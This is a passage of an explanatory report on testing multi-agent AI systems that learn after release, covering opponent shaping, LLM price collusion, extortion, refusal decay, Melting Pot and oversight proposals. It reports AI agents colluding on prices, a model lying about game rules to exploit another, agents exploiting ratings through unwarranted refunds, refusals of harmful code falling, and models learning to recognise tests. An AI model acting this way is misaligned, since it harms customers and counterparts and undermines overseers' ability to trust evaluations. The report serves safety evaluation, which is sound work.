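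| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Simple against simple | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA against simple | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit for tat. When a LOLA agent played a simple learner, both scored higher than two simple learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. As with extortion, a learner can benefit from playing an opponent that shapes it and still get the smaller share. In repeated matching pennies, where simple learners had failed to settle, LOLA pairs reached the equilibrium almost every time.

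LOLA needs information that a real opponent would rarely provide. In these experiments, the agents could read each other's weights. In another, harder game, two agents collected coins, and an agent lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the opponent's policy from its moves, which is only a little better than picking up coins regardless of colour.

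LOLA also assumes that the opponent is a simple learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return, and proposes a version that corrects the inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) mentions another fix, stable opponent shaping, which combines LOLA with a method that has stronger convergence guarantees.

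When LOLA was trained from sampled games, the policies stayed fixed within each game and changed only between batches of games. Foerster and colleagues compare this to a company that uses data from its fleet of self-driving cars to train and send out new policies. Cursor's Composer follows a similar schedule. A tester who watched only one game would see two frozen players and could miss the shaping, because it happens from one batch to the next.

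### What a fixed player risks

A frozen player can still be exploited, because an opponent has unlimited time to study it. In the study by Akata and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 cooperated through the last round with a cooperative partner. An opponent that knew this could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. With that study's payoffs, the opponent would earn 82 points and GPT-4 would earn 72, instead of 80 each. Because the researchers reset the prompt between games, the same strategy would work in every game.

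A player that learned across games could start defecting in the tenth round. But the opponent might then defect in the ninth, and cooperation could unravel round by round until each player earned only 50. The learner would have fixed a small weakness and lost 22 points per game. Learning helps more when the initial policy is bad. Against a constant defector, a player that starts out always cooperating earns 0 forever if it is frozen, but can earn 1 if it learns.

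In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, learning helps protect a player from exploitation. Suppose a frozen rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. An opponent that always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points a round, or 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds. A no-regret learner would adjust its play. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies how much an opponent can still win from such a learner, using the example of a penalty kicker who knows how the goalkeeper updates. With a typical step size, the gain grows like the square root of the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds that is on the order of 100 points, although the exact figure depends on the game.

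The kicker earns this by alternating between sides so the goalkeeper is always slightly behind. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that random errors in the goalkeeper's information do not generally prevent this. The learning goalkeeper still gives up far less than the frozen one does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' payoffs are not opposed, and no such limit stops an extortioner from taking its larger share in every round.

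### When a test of the starting policy still holds

Slow updates keep a test valid for a while. As a rough calculation, suppose each update changes the probability of cooperating, after any given history, by at most 0.1 percentage points. The chance that one update alters the course of a ten-round game is then at most 10 × 0.001, or 1%. Payoffs range from 0 to 5, so the average score changes by at most 0.05 points a round. After the 72 updates that Composer could receive in 15 days, the upper bound on that chance rises to 72%, so the old test guarantees very little. Behavior would change less if the updates partly cancelled out. But steady pressure in one direction, such as an extortioner's, would eventually bring even a very slow learner to the same endpoint.

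Short interactions help for a related reason. When an opponent gains by keeping a learner's strategy changing, as the kicker does, its total gain grows roughly with the size of the learner's updates multiplied by the number of rounds. In a single ten-round game with small updates, the opponent can gain little. But if the learner isn't reset between games, a hundred short games can change it as much as one long game.

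The third favourable case is a dominant action, one that earns the most whatever the other player does. Defection is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a learner that follows its score will move towards it against any opponent. If the tested policy already defects, learning gives it no reason to stop. Braverman and colleagues make a similar point about auctions, where buyers quickly learn to avoid bids that are always worse than some alternative. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, has no dominant policy.

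Dominance also has to hold in the reward that drives the updates, which may differ from the game score. Composer's reward comes from programmers' reactions, so defecting could earn it more points in every round of a test while training made it more cooperative, or the reverse.

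## Experiments with fixed and with learning agents

Competing sellers face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all earn more when prices stay high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the rest. Researchers have put both learning algorithms and frozen language models into the same kind of simulated market, so pricing is a good way to test whether an agent's weights have to change for its strategy to change.

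### Two routes to high prices

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with learning algorithms. Two sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time, and each used Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of what price a will earn in the long run in situation s, such as after a certain pair of prices. After each round it moves one estimate towards what happened:

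Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next price a′, and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. After long training, they charged more than competing sellers would. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for several rounds, and then both returned to the higher price. Testing the table before training would not have revealed the high prices or the punishment.

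Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with language models. Each model received a plain-language instruction to maximise long-run profit, along with past prices and its own sales, and could write itself short notes for the next round. The models' weights never changed, yet prices rose above the competitive level much sooner than with Q-learning. The first experiments used GPT-4, and the researchers later found the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

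The wording of the prompt affected prices. When the prompt repeated that the firm should focus on long-run profit, profits came close to those of a monopolist controlling both firms. When it mentioned that lower prices could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices than without the change.

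Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to four sellers and to models from four companies, using each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. The competitive price in this market is 1.33, at which each seller earns 0.08 a round. A monopolist would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each product. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, it earns 0.34 for that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others charge the competitive price from the next round on, the seller earns 0.12 less per round than it did at 2.05, which more than cancels its gain after two rounds.

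The table shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured when all four used the same model, averaged over 20 runs of 200 rounds.

| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano did not compete, though. Its prices never settled and drifted above even the monopoly level, where too many customers stopped buying. Prices did not settle in any market where at least two sellers used it. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to open with the highest price, and its rivals priced a few cents below it. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 nano. A tester who ran each model only against copies of itself would not have predicted that order.

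These results show that collusive pricing does not require weight updates. A Q-learner has to discover high prices by playing, whereas a language model can reach them using what it learned before release and a short record of the game. Fish and colleagues say it is still unknown what in that earlier training makes the models avoid price wars.

The evidence from Q-learning is also less settled than the original result suggests. Lee reviews later studies in which prices were high because the algorithms had experimented too little, or in which the algorithm's design determined whether prices ended up competitive. Q-learners also need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. Lee also cites a field study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both local rivals adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests the problem also occurs outside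 simulations, although the margins alone do not show whether the software was still learning.

### Training on a player's own score

Changing the weights can turn a cooperative model into a greedy one. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself, and each player's reward was its own score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model at first scored higher on average than constant defection would, then drifted towards constant defection. The prompt called the actions A and B, so the models were not simply responding to the word "defect".

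A second game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. Every round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Both send a message and then claim some of ten coins. If their claims add up to more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to the claims. When both claim all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. When the player with the winning hand claims all ten and the other claims none, the first gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so both average 50 over many rounds.

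Training on each player's own score led to the first outcome. The models told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin. Training on the sum of both scores led almost to the second, but the resulting players were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore tried a third method, Advantage Alignment, which is a form of opponent shaping. Like LOLA, it takes account of how the other player will respond, but it needs far less computation. It replaces the usual learning signal for a move at time t with

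A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A₁(k)

The advantages A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than average a move turned out for the player and for its opponent, respectively. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ makes older rounds count less. For example, a generous move might have A₁ = −1 and A₂ = 2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the player's advantage on its only earlier move was 2, the signal is −1 + 3.24 = 2.24, so training makes generosity more likely. If it was −2, the signal is −1 − 3.24 = −4.24, so training makes generosity less likely. The player therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

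These are the average scores in Trust-and-Split for versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| First player trained on | Second player trained on | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of scores | Sum of scores | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of scores | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |

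The 41.6 is an average over eight training runs, two of which ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The method also failed on another model, Olmo3 7B, whose outputs became malformed in all three runs, though the researchers had not tuned the settings for that model. Training also requires the other player's rewards, which a company would rarely know for a competitor's agent.

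Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to pull ahead. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the resulting split. A single run against GPT-5 nano went much the same way. But when the frozen player had been trained with Advantage Alignment, new learners could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

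Both opponents were frozen, so the second's protection came from its policy, which, like grim trigger, made cooperation the best response. GPT-OSS-120B's weakness was also in its weights from the start, but to find it, a tester would have needed an opponent that kept searching.

### Shaping a language model that learns

If both players learn, one can learn to steer the other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. An ordinary learner updated its adapter after every 20-round game to raise its own score. Its opponent, the shaper, updated only after every five games and was trained to raise its total score across all five. The shaper could therefore learn to give up points in one game to gain more in later games, after the other player had changed. Unlike LOLA in its original experiments, the shaper had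 access only to past moves, not to the other player's weights.

These were the average scores per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither does. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they both choose the risky option, but a player who chooses it alone does worse than one who plays safe. Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where ordinary learners had usually settled on the safe option.

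In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. For a while it cooperated just enough to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly withdrew even that cooperation. The learner ended with a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual defection. The researchers measured these scores with both players' weights frozen, so they do not show whether the learner would have escaped with more training. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past moves did not produce the same advantage, so the shaper's extra information cannot explain the result on its own.

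In another experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the labels for the two actions until the learner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. A snapshot evaluation at that point would have shown three very different players. But their starting policies had almost no effect on the scores after training against a shaper. The three learners scored 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 a round, while their opponents scored between 3.95 and 3.99.

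The shaper's goal had a much larger effect. When the researchers changed its reward so that mutual cooperation scored highest, the players cooperated and the learner earned 2.86. An ordinary learner with the same payoffs and update rule could therefore end up near 0.10 or near 2.86, depending on its opponent's goal.

### Extortion without a change of weights

A player with fixed weights can still be shaped if it adapts in context. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small recurrent networks, which carry a summary of past moves from round to round. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, both players received 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the other player received −1.

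During training, each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple random strategies that reacted only to the previous round. It had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the simple strategies, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents learned to defect.

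That second result seems odd, since more information should help. The researchers explain it by breaking the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent against the simple strategies alone. It learned to identify its opponent and find a good response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent responded to pressure by cooperating more.
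3. They let two such extortioners train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and their updates made the change last.

An agent that is told whom it faces has less need to adapt during the game, so its opponent has less opportunity to influence it. With one of the two training methods, the third step was also fragile, and some pairs later went back to defecting.

With the same method, the new agent in step 2 earned about 1.25 a round. Its frozen opponent can have earned at most 0.5, because every round in which one player exploits the other lowers the combined score. With the second method, the new agent earned about 0.9, which is less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation but still more than its opponent earned.

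Extortion therefore works against players that only adapt in context, as well as against players that learn by updating their weights. Testing the frozen agent only against the simple strategies from step 1 would have missed this weakness, and the agent would have appeared to respond well to every opponent. Weis and colleagues expect their results to apply to language models because language models also adapt in context. They have not tested this, and the game studies described earlier found that language models adapt unevenly.

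### Training towards a chosen result

Comparisons of tuned and untuned agents can also be hard to interpret, because researchers may train agents for the behaviour they then measure. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) used Gemma 3 12B in five classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. They rewarded the model for answering questions about the game correctly and for choosing the action from a target equilibrium. Pairs of players rarely reached the target before training. Afterwards they reached it much more often, except in chicken, where the improvement also required a second trained model to adjust the players' instructions.

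In the prisoner's dilemma, the target was mutual defection, so success meant less cooperation. In a repeated version with the rules hidden, agents with memory but no training moved only slightly towards the target, while trained agents were 11.15% more likely to play it. This shows that weight updates can add to the effect of memory. It doesn't show what an agent would learn if nobody had chosen the answer in advance.

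Another of their experiments does not have this problem. They trained one player of matching pennies to raise its own score and left the other as released. The trained player won clearly more on average, so the frozen player must have been predictable.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models for games in which some players have hidden roles and the group votes on whom to trust. Training only on wins and losses did not reliably improve the models' play, because one result at the end of a long game gives little information about which statement or vote mattered. The models improved when the researchers also rewarded them for reading other players correctly and for influencing those players. Greed in the prisoner's dilemma is easier to learn, since defecting raises the score in the same round. Learning during deployment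 might therefore make an agent greedier well before it makes the agent a better negotiator.

### Refusals that weaken with experience

Learning can also affect behaviour that the reward does not measure. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Developers at least choose the data for fine-tuning, whereas an agent that learns from experience produces much of its own training data.

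Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several learning agents. One method, Absolute-Zero, has a model write coding problems for itself and train on its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested was less safe after this self-training. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Most of these models were base models, which had received little safety training, so a finished assistant may not decline by the same amount. But a separate agent trained to use a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

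The clearest numbers come from an agent whose weights did not change. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of software tasks and let it write down strategies that worked. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes.

| | Refused | Produced working harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With notes | 54.4% | 20.6% |
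| With notes and a reminder to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, because in a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor produced code that worked. The experiment also had no control with an equally long set of unrelated notes, so some of the fall in refusals may have come from filling the context with coding material rather than from the lessons themselves.

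An agent's notes can also change its behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety held steady for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made related mistakes when the researchers gave them records of past successes written for the test, but none did without the records.

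Changing the software around a model can have a similar effect. After an automatic search improved one agent's coding workflow, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and picked the best one, which tended to mean the most complete one, even when the task was harmful.

### How close the experiments come to real use

None of these experiments followed a deployed agent as it learned from customers. The experiments on pricing and on written notes are the closest to current products. They used large or commercially available models, and Fish and colleagues report that companies including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. In both sets of experiments, behaviour changed while the weights stayed fixed.

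The evidence on weight updates comes from smaller models, or from networks that cannot use language. The training also concentrated much more on a single strategic problem than learning in use would. Weis and colleagues collected 20,000 games in each of 30 training phases, or 60 million rounds of the same game. Garcia Segura and colleagues used 500 rounds per training cycle, or at least 100,000 over 200 cycles if each cycle counted as one epoch. An agent that serves customers would meet the same strategic problem less often, among many unrelated tasks.

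Some effects appeared quickly, though. A small model started exploiting GPT-OSS-120B after only 50 training steps. At one update every five hours, Cursor's Composer would receive 50 updates in about ten days. These updates are not equivalent to the small model's training steps, because Composer does not learn from a game score. Cursor has also not reported how successive versions of Composer behave towards other agents.

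## How to evaluate groups of agents that keep learning

When two agents keep learning, the policy that a snapshot evaluation measures is only the first point on a path. Write θ_t for the first agent's weights after t updates and φ_t for the second agent's. Then

θ_{t+1} = U₁(θ_t, g_t, e_t)

φ_{t+1} = U₂(φ_t, g_t, f_t)

Here g_t is the record of the games the two agents have played against each other since the last update. Everything else each agent has learned from, such as work for customers, goes into e_t for the first agent and f_t for the second. Both sets of weights affect g_t, so nobody can predict how one agent's weights will change without also predicting the other's.

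A test of an agent that learns alongside others has to cover its starting policy, its update rule, the other agents and how they learn, and the rest of its experience. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that once agents adapt, a list of equilibria no longer covers everything that can go wrong.

A tester can separate these influences by changing one at a time. Suppose the tester has three saved checkpoints, three streams of experience (ordinary customers, cooperative partners and hostile partners) and four opponents (tit for tat, a constant defector, an ordinary learner and an agent trained to steer learners). With learning on, these give 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. With learning off and the notes reset, the stream has no effect, so there are only 3 × 4 = 12. Running each of the 48 combinations 20 times takes 960 runs. Comparing the runs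 with learning on and off shows what the update rule adds.

The stream of inputs is the hardest part of the evaluation to supply. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes sandboxes in which a learning system goes through many sessions before release. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to what the system does, or from the system's own choices about what to do next. A script is easy to repeat, but it leaves out how a system's behaviour changes what people send it.

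### Five things to measure

The first measurement is behaviour over time. At set intervals, the tester copies the learner, switches off learning in the copy, runs a fixed set of games and deletes the copy. The original continues without being exposed to the test. The results should include the learner's chance of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round, because an average score can stay the same while the policy changes. The run also has to be long enough, since a tester who stopped after 50 rounds would have missed the collapse of the customer-service agent studied by Shao and colleagues. Song and colleagues recommend comparing a learner that resets before each item with one whose updates accumulate, which separates the effect of the latest experience from that of all the earlier ones.

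Sensitivity to starting conditions is how far two nearly identical learners move apart. The tester starts two copies that differ in one early game and measures the distance d between their action probabilities after each update. If the distance grows exponentially, then

d_t ≈ d₀e^{λt}, so λ ≈ (1/t) ln(d_t/d₀)

Mathematicians call λ a Lyapunov exponent. If a gap of 0.1 percentage points grows to 0.8 after ten updates, λ is about 0.21 per update. At that rate, the gap would reach 10 points after about 22 updates, or about four and a half days at one update every five hours. Measuring the starting policy ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 11 updates.

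Learners can also settle into different habits depending on where they start. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a tester can prove a system unpredictable with one pair of runs, but can't prove it predictable with any number of well-behaved runs. If 60 independent runs all end well, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such runs end badly. This estimate applies only to streams like the ones tested, and an attacker would choose a different one.

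Exploitability is how much an opponent gains by steering the learner. To measure it, the tester trains one opponent against a frozen copy of the learner and another against the learner as it keeps learning, rewarding the second for its total score over many games. The difference between their scores is a lower bound on this gain, because a longer search might find a better strategy. The tester should report both players' scores, because learning can raise the exploited player's score while the opponent's rises much more, as in the extortion example.

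To measure recovery, the tester records how the agent plays with a good partner, exposes it to a bad one, and then counts how many games with good partners it needs before its play returns to normal. A second copy of the agent plays with a neutral partner during the middle period, to show how much its play would have changed without the bad partner. The length of the bad period can matter a lot. The agent with notes from the earlier example cooperates if it puts the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player above 1/17. After 20 constant defectors, one correctly recorded grim-trigger player is enough to restore cooperation, because the estimate rises to 2/23. After 980 defectors, it takes 61 correctly recorded grim-trigger players. An agent that never changes needs no games to recover, so the tester also has to report how the agent scored against the bad partner.

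The last measurement is how far a change spreads across copies. The tester teaches one copy a harmless, recognizable habit, such as an unusual opening message, then looks for it in copies that had no contact with the tester. Copies that share weights may all acquire the habit at the next update, while copies that share notes or talk to each other can pass it along step by step. If each newly affected copy passes the habit to an average of 1.5 others in the next cycle, the tenth cycle adds about 58 new cases. If the average is 0.8, the habit dies out. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could also spread between copies through shared memory or online learning.

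### Failures that individual scores can hide

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways a group can fail. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. The first two usually lower the agents' scores, but collusion raises them, as in the pricing experiments, while customers outside the game pay higher prices. A test of pricing agents therefore has to record what buyers pay as well as what sellers earn.

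A group can also fail because of how its members adapt. Hammond and colleagues cite work on second-price auctions in which automated bidding agents failed to learn to bid their true values, which is the best strategy in such auctions. They also cite a result in which changing how much learners experiment altered the number and stability of the equilibria. A tester who tries only the settings a developer plans to use could miss such a shift, so nearby settings need testing too.

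Results for two agents may not extend to fifty. In some mathematical models, learning usually becomes chaotic as the number of agents rises, though Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case among leading AI systems in early 2025. Their best-known example of group instability is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs worsened the crash but did not cause it. Programs with similar strategies can all react to one signal at the same moment. Tests should therefore give many copies of one model the same news at once and record their behaviour every second or minute.

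Cooperation can also change over generations of agents without any weight updates. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), reported by Hammond and colleagues, groups of copies of one model played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among copies of Claude. It started near 70% among copies of GPT-4 and then fell, and it was often below 60% among copies of Gemini. The researchers ran each group only five times, and the models are now old, but a test of one generation would not have shown the decline in the GPT-4 groups.

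### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, built at DeepMind and Google Brain, is the best-developed test of how agents treat strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes its 21 game worlds, called substrates, and about 85 test scenarios. Each scenario combines a substrate with a background population of bots that the tested agents have never met. In the substrate Clean Up, players earn points by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone cleans the river. One of the Clean Up bots cleans only when others do.

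Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background bots. If m of the N players are tested agents, the score is

(1/m) Σ c_i E[R_i]

where c_i is 1 for a tested agent and 0 for a bot, R_i is the player's total reward, and E averages over the possible line-ups. In resident mode, tested agents outnumber the bots. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the bots' conventions. A third mode, universalization, fills every place with the same policy to see what happens if everyone behaves that way.

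Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car maker to explain why all three are needed. The company cannot know whether its cars will be rare on the road or the majority. A company that sells negotiating agents faces the same uncertainty.

The results show that scores earned with familiar partners can be misleading. In a stag hunt, two kinds of agent trained to maximize the group's reward scored about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but did much worse with strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In a chemistry game, some agents did well until one policy had to fill every role. Each had specialized in part of the task and relied on the others to do the rest.

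Melting Pot does not allow weight updates during a test. The agents do have a recurrent memory, so they can react to what happens within an episode of 1,000 steps, much as a language model reacts to its context. The bots are frozen as well. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) restates the protocol and calls what it measures social generalization. Testing agents that keep learning would require several changes:

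| Part of the test | Melting Pot | Version for learners |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agents | Fixed weights | Weights and notes carry over between episodes |
| Partners | Fixed bots | Fixed, learning and steering partners, restored to the same checkpoint before each run |
| Exploiters | Trained against the bots | Trained against the tested agents |
| Universalization | Copies of one fixed policy | Copies that start out the same and then learn separately or together |
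| Result | One score per scenario | A score at each stage of learning |

Switching learning on would also undermine the test, which depends on unfamiliar partners, because the agent will have trained on each partner after one episode. The tester therefore needs one set of partners for the agent to learn from and another for measurement. The second set can stay unfamiliar if the tester pairs it only with copies of the agent that have learning switched off, then deletes those copies.

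The original suite estimates the highest achievable score against the bots by training agents called exploiters, each on a single scenario, for up to a billion steps. In the new version, exploiters would show how much a determined opponent could take from the tested agents.

Melting Pot's agents saw small images and used no language, so its 2021 scores are weak evidence about language models. But its method of testing agents with partners they did not train with applies to language models too.

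### What it costs to keep up

A product that gets a new checkpoint every five hours, the length of Composer's training cycle, goes through about 34 versions a week. With 34 versions each, two such products have 1,156 possible pairs of versions, and three have 39,304 possible three-way combinations.

However, most of these pairs are never in service together. If each product has one version in service at a time and the two products never update simultaneously, each update creates one new pair, for a total of 34 + 34 − 1 = 67 pairs over the week. The full number matters only if customers can keep using old versions or developers often go back to them.

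For short games, the cost is manageable. If testing a pair takes 2,000 ten-round games and each agent uses 1,000 tokens per move, the test uses 40 million tokens, which cost $40 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Testing all 1,156 pairs would cost about $46,000 a week, and testing only the 67 that meet would cost about $2,700. Time is a tighter limit. A pair may be in service for only an hour or two before one of the products changes, so tests on tasks that take a day cannot finish in time.

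These figures cover only frozen copies. Finding out how a product will change as it learns takes far more computation. To run its learning one week ahead on three streams of experience, with five repeats of each and 34 updates per run, a developer would need 3 × 5 × 34 = 510 updates, as many as the product itself goes through in 15 weeks. Nobody could do this for every new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update is infeasible when systems change often and differently for each user. They propose using sandbox runs to train monitors that forecast how a deployed system will change.

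| Approach | Pair tests a week | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible pair | 1,156 | The effects of future learning |
| Every pair that meets | 67 | Pairs created by a return to an old version |
| Each version once, with one partner | 34 | Most failures specific to one pair |
| Random sample | About 255 | Rare failures |
| Retest after measured drift | 16 in the example below | Changes that the short check does not cover |

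If 12 of the 1,156 pairs are bad, the random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Testing each version once takes far fewer tests and is sure to include any version that plays badly with every partner. But if only one pair is bad, those 34 tests have just a 3% chance of including it.

To decide when drift calls for a full retest, evaluators first run a short check of every version on the same set of game histories. Suppose each update shifts the chance of cooperating by 0.1 percentage points, always in the same direction, and a shift of 1 point triggers a full test. Each product then needs a full test at the start of the week and after updates 10, 20 and 30. The check has to compare each version with the last fully tested one, because consecutive versions differ by only 0.1 points and would never trigger a test. Testing these four versions of one product against the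 corresponding four of the other makes 16 pairs.

The short check takes little work only if the tester can read the model's probabilities directly. A tester who sees only the moves would need to sample each version's move about 39,000 times after each history to reliably detect a change in probability from 50% to 51%. A small change can also matter a great deal if it moves a learner across a threshold between cooperating and defecting.

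Retesting after drift is the best of these approaches for a product that changes every few hours, provided the tester adds a few random pairs each week. If the random pairs reveal problems that the short check missed, the check needs new histories. Forward runs from a few checkpoints can then show which changes to watch for.

### The Oxford proposals

In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez proposes that test reports state how long their results are likely to hold. Barez also suggests four other measures and describes none of them as fully developed.

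A drift bound would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that passed its tests, and to be retested automatically if it moves further. It is hard to decide how to measure that distance. Distance between weights is a poor measure because some weights matter far more than others. Distance in behaviour depends on which situations the tester includes. Bounding each agent also does not limit how much the group's behaviour can change, since two agents can both stay within their bounds while the outcome of their games changes completely.

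Update logs would record the data a model was trained on after release, but not the effect of that data. A log could also run to billions of tokens, and much of it may be private. Logs become more useful if the developer also saves a checkpoint after each update. If a bad habit appeared somewhere in 72 updates and then stayed, a tester can check the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the updates that cannot contain the change, and repeat. This takes at most seven tests to find the update that introduced the habit, and the tester can then look up its data in the log.

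Compartmentalisation would keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the system and confine learning to another. But according to the article itself, nothing currently separates "safety weights" from "capability weights" in a neural network. Even perfect separation might not be enough, since notes alone made the coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues refuse far fewer harmful requests.

Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. The strongest objection, which comes from the article itself, is that a model that keeps learning during testing also learns from the tests, so it may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. It could also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously only during them.

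Deleting the tested copies solves the first problem but not the second. It also requires the developer's help, because an outsider who tests through the ordinary product cannot switch learning off or keep the conversations out of the next update. A model may also recognize a test without having trained on one. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluators have to allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it. As a precaution, evaluators running a game study could make test opponents look like ordinary customers' agents, with similar messages and delays.

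Barez also hopes researchers will learn to check a model's internal mechanisms. If 50 internal features produce refusals, a developer could check those 50 after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. But current methods describe a fixed model, and he says nobody has mature tools for tracking features as a model learns.

Other proposals would make the learner itself easier to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive update rules, under which differences between two copies of an agent shrink when both receive the same experience. If each update shrinks a difference by 10%, less than a tenth of it remains after 22 updates. An old test would then stay informative for longer. But the agent would also lose what it was supposed to remember, such as a customer's preferences, at the same rate.

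They also suggest circuit breakers that pause learning or undo it when a monitor can no longer predict the system. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar controls for groups, such as enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies, and limits on the size, frequency and timing of updates. For example, two products could take turns updating. Each change in their play would then follow an update to only one of them, making its cause easier to find, though this would not reduce the number of pairs that meet.

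### Rules that already allow for learning after release

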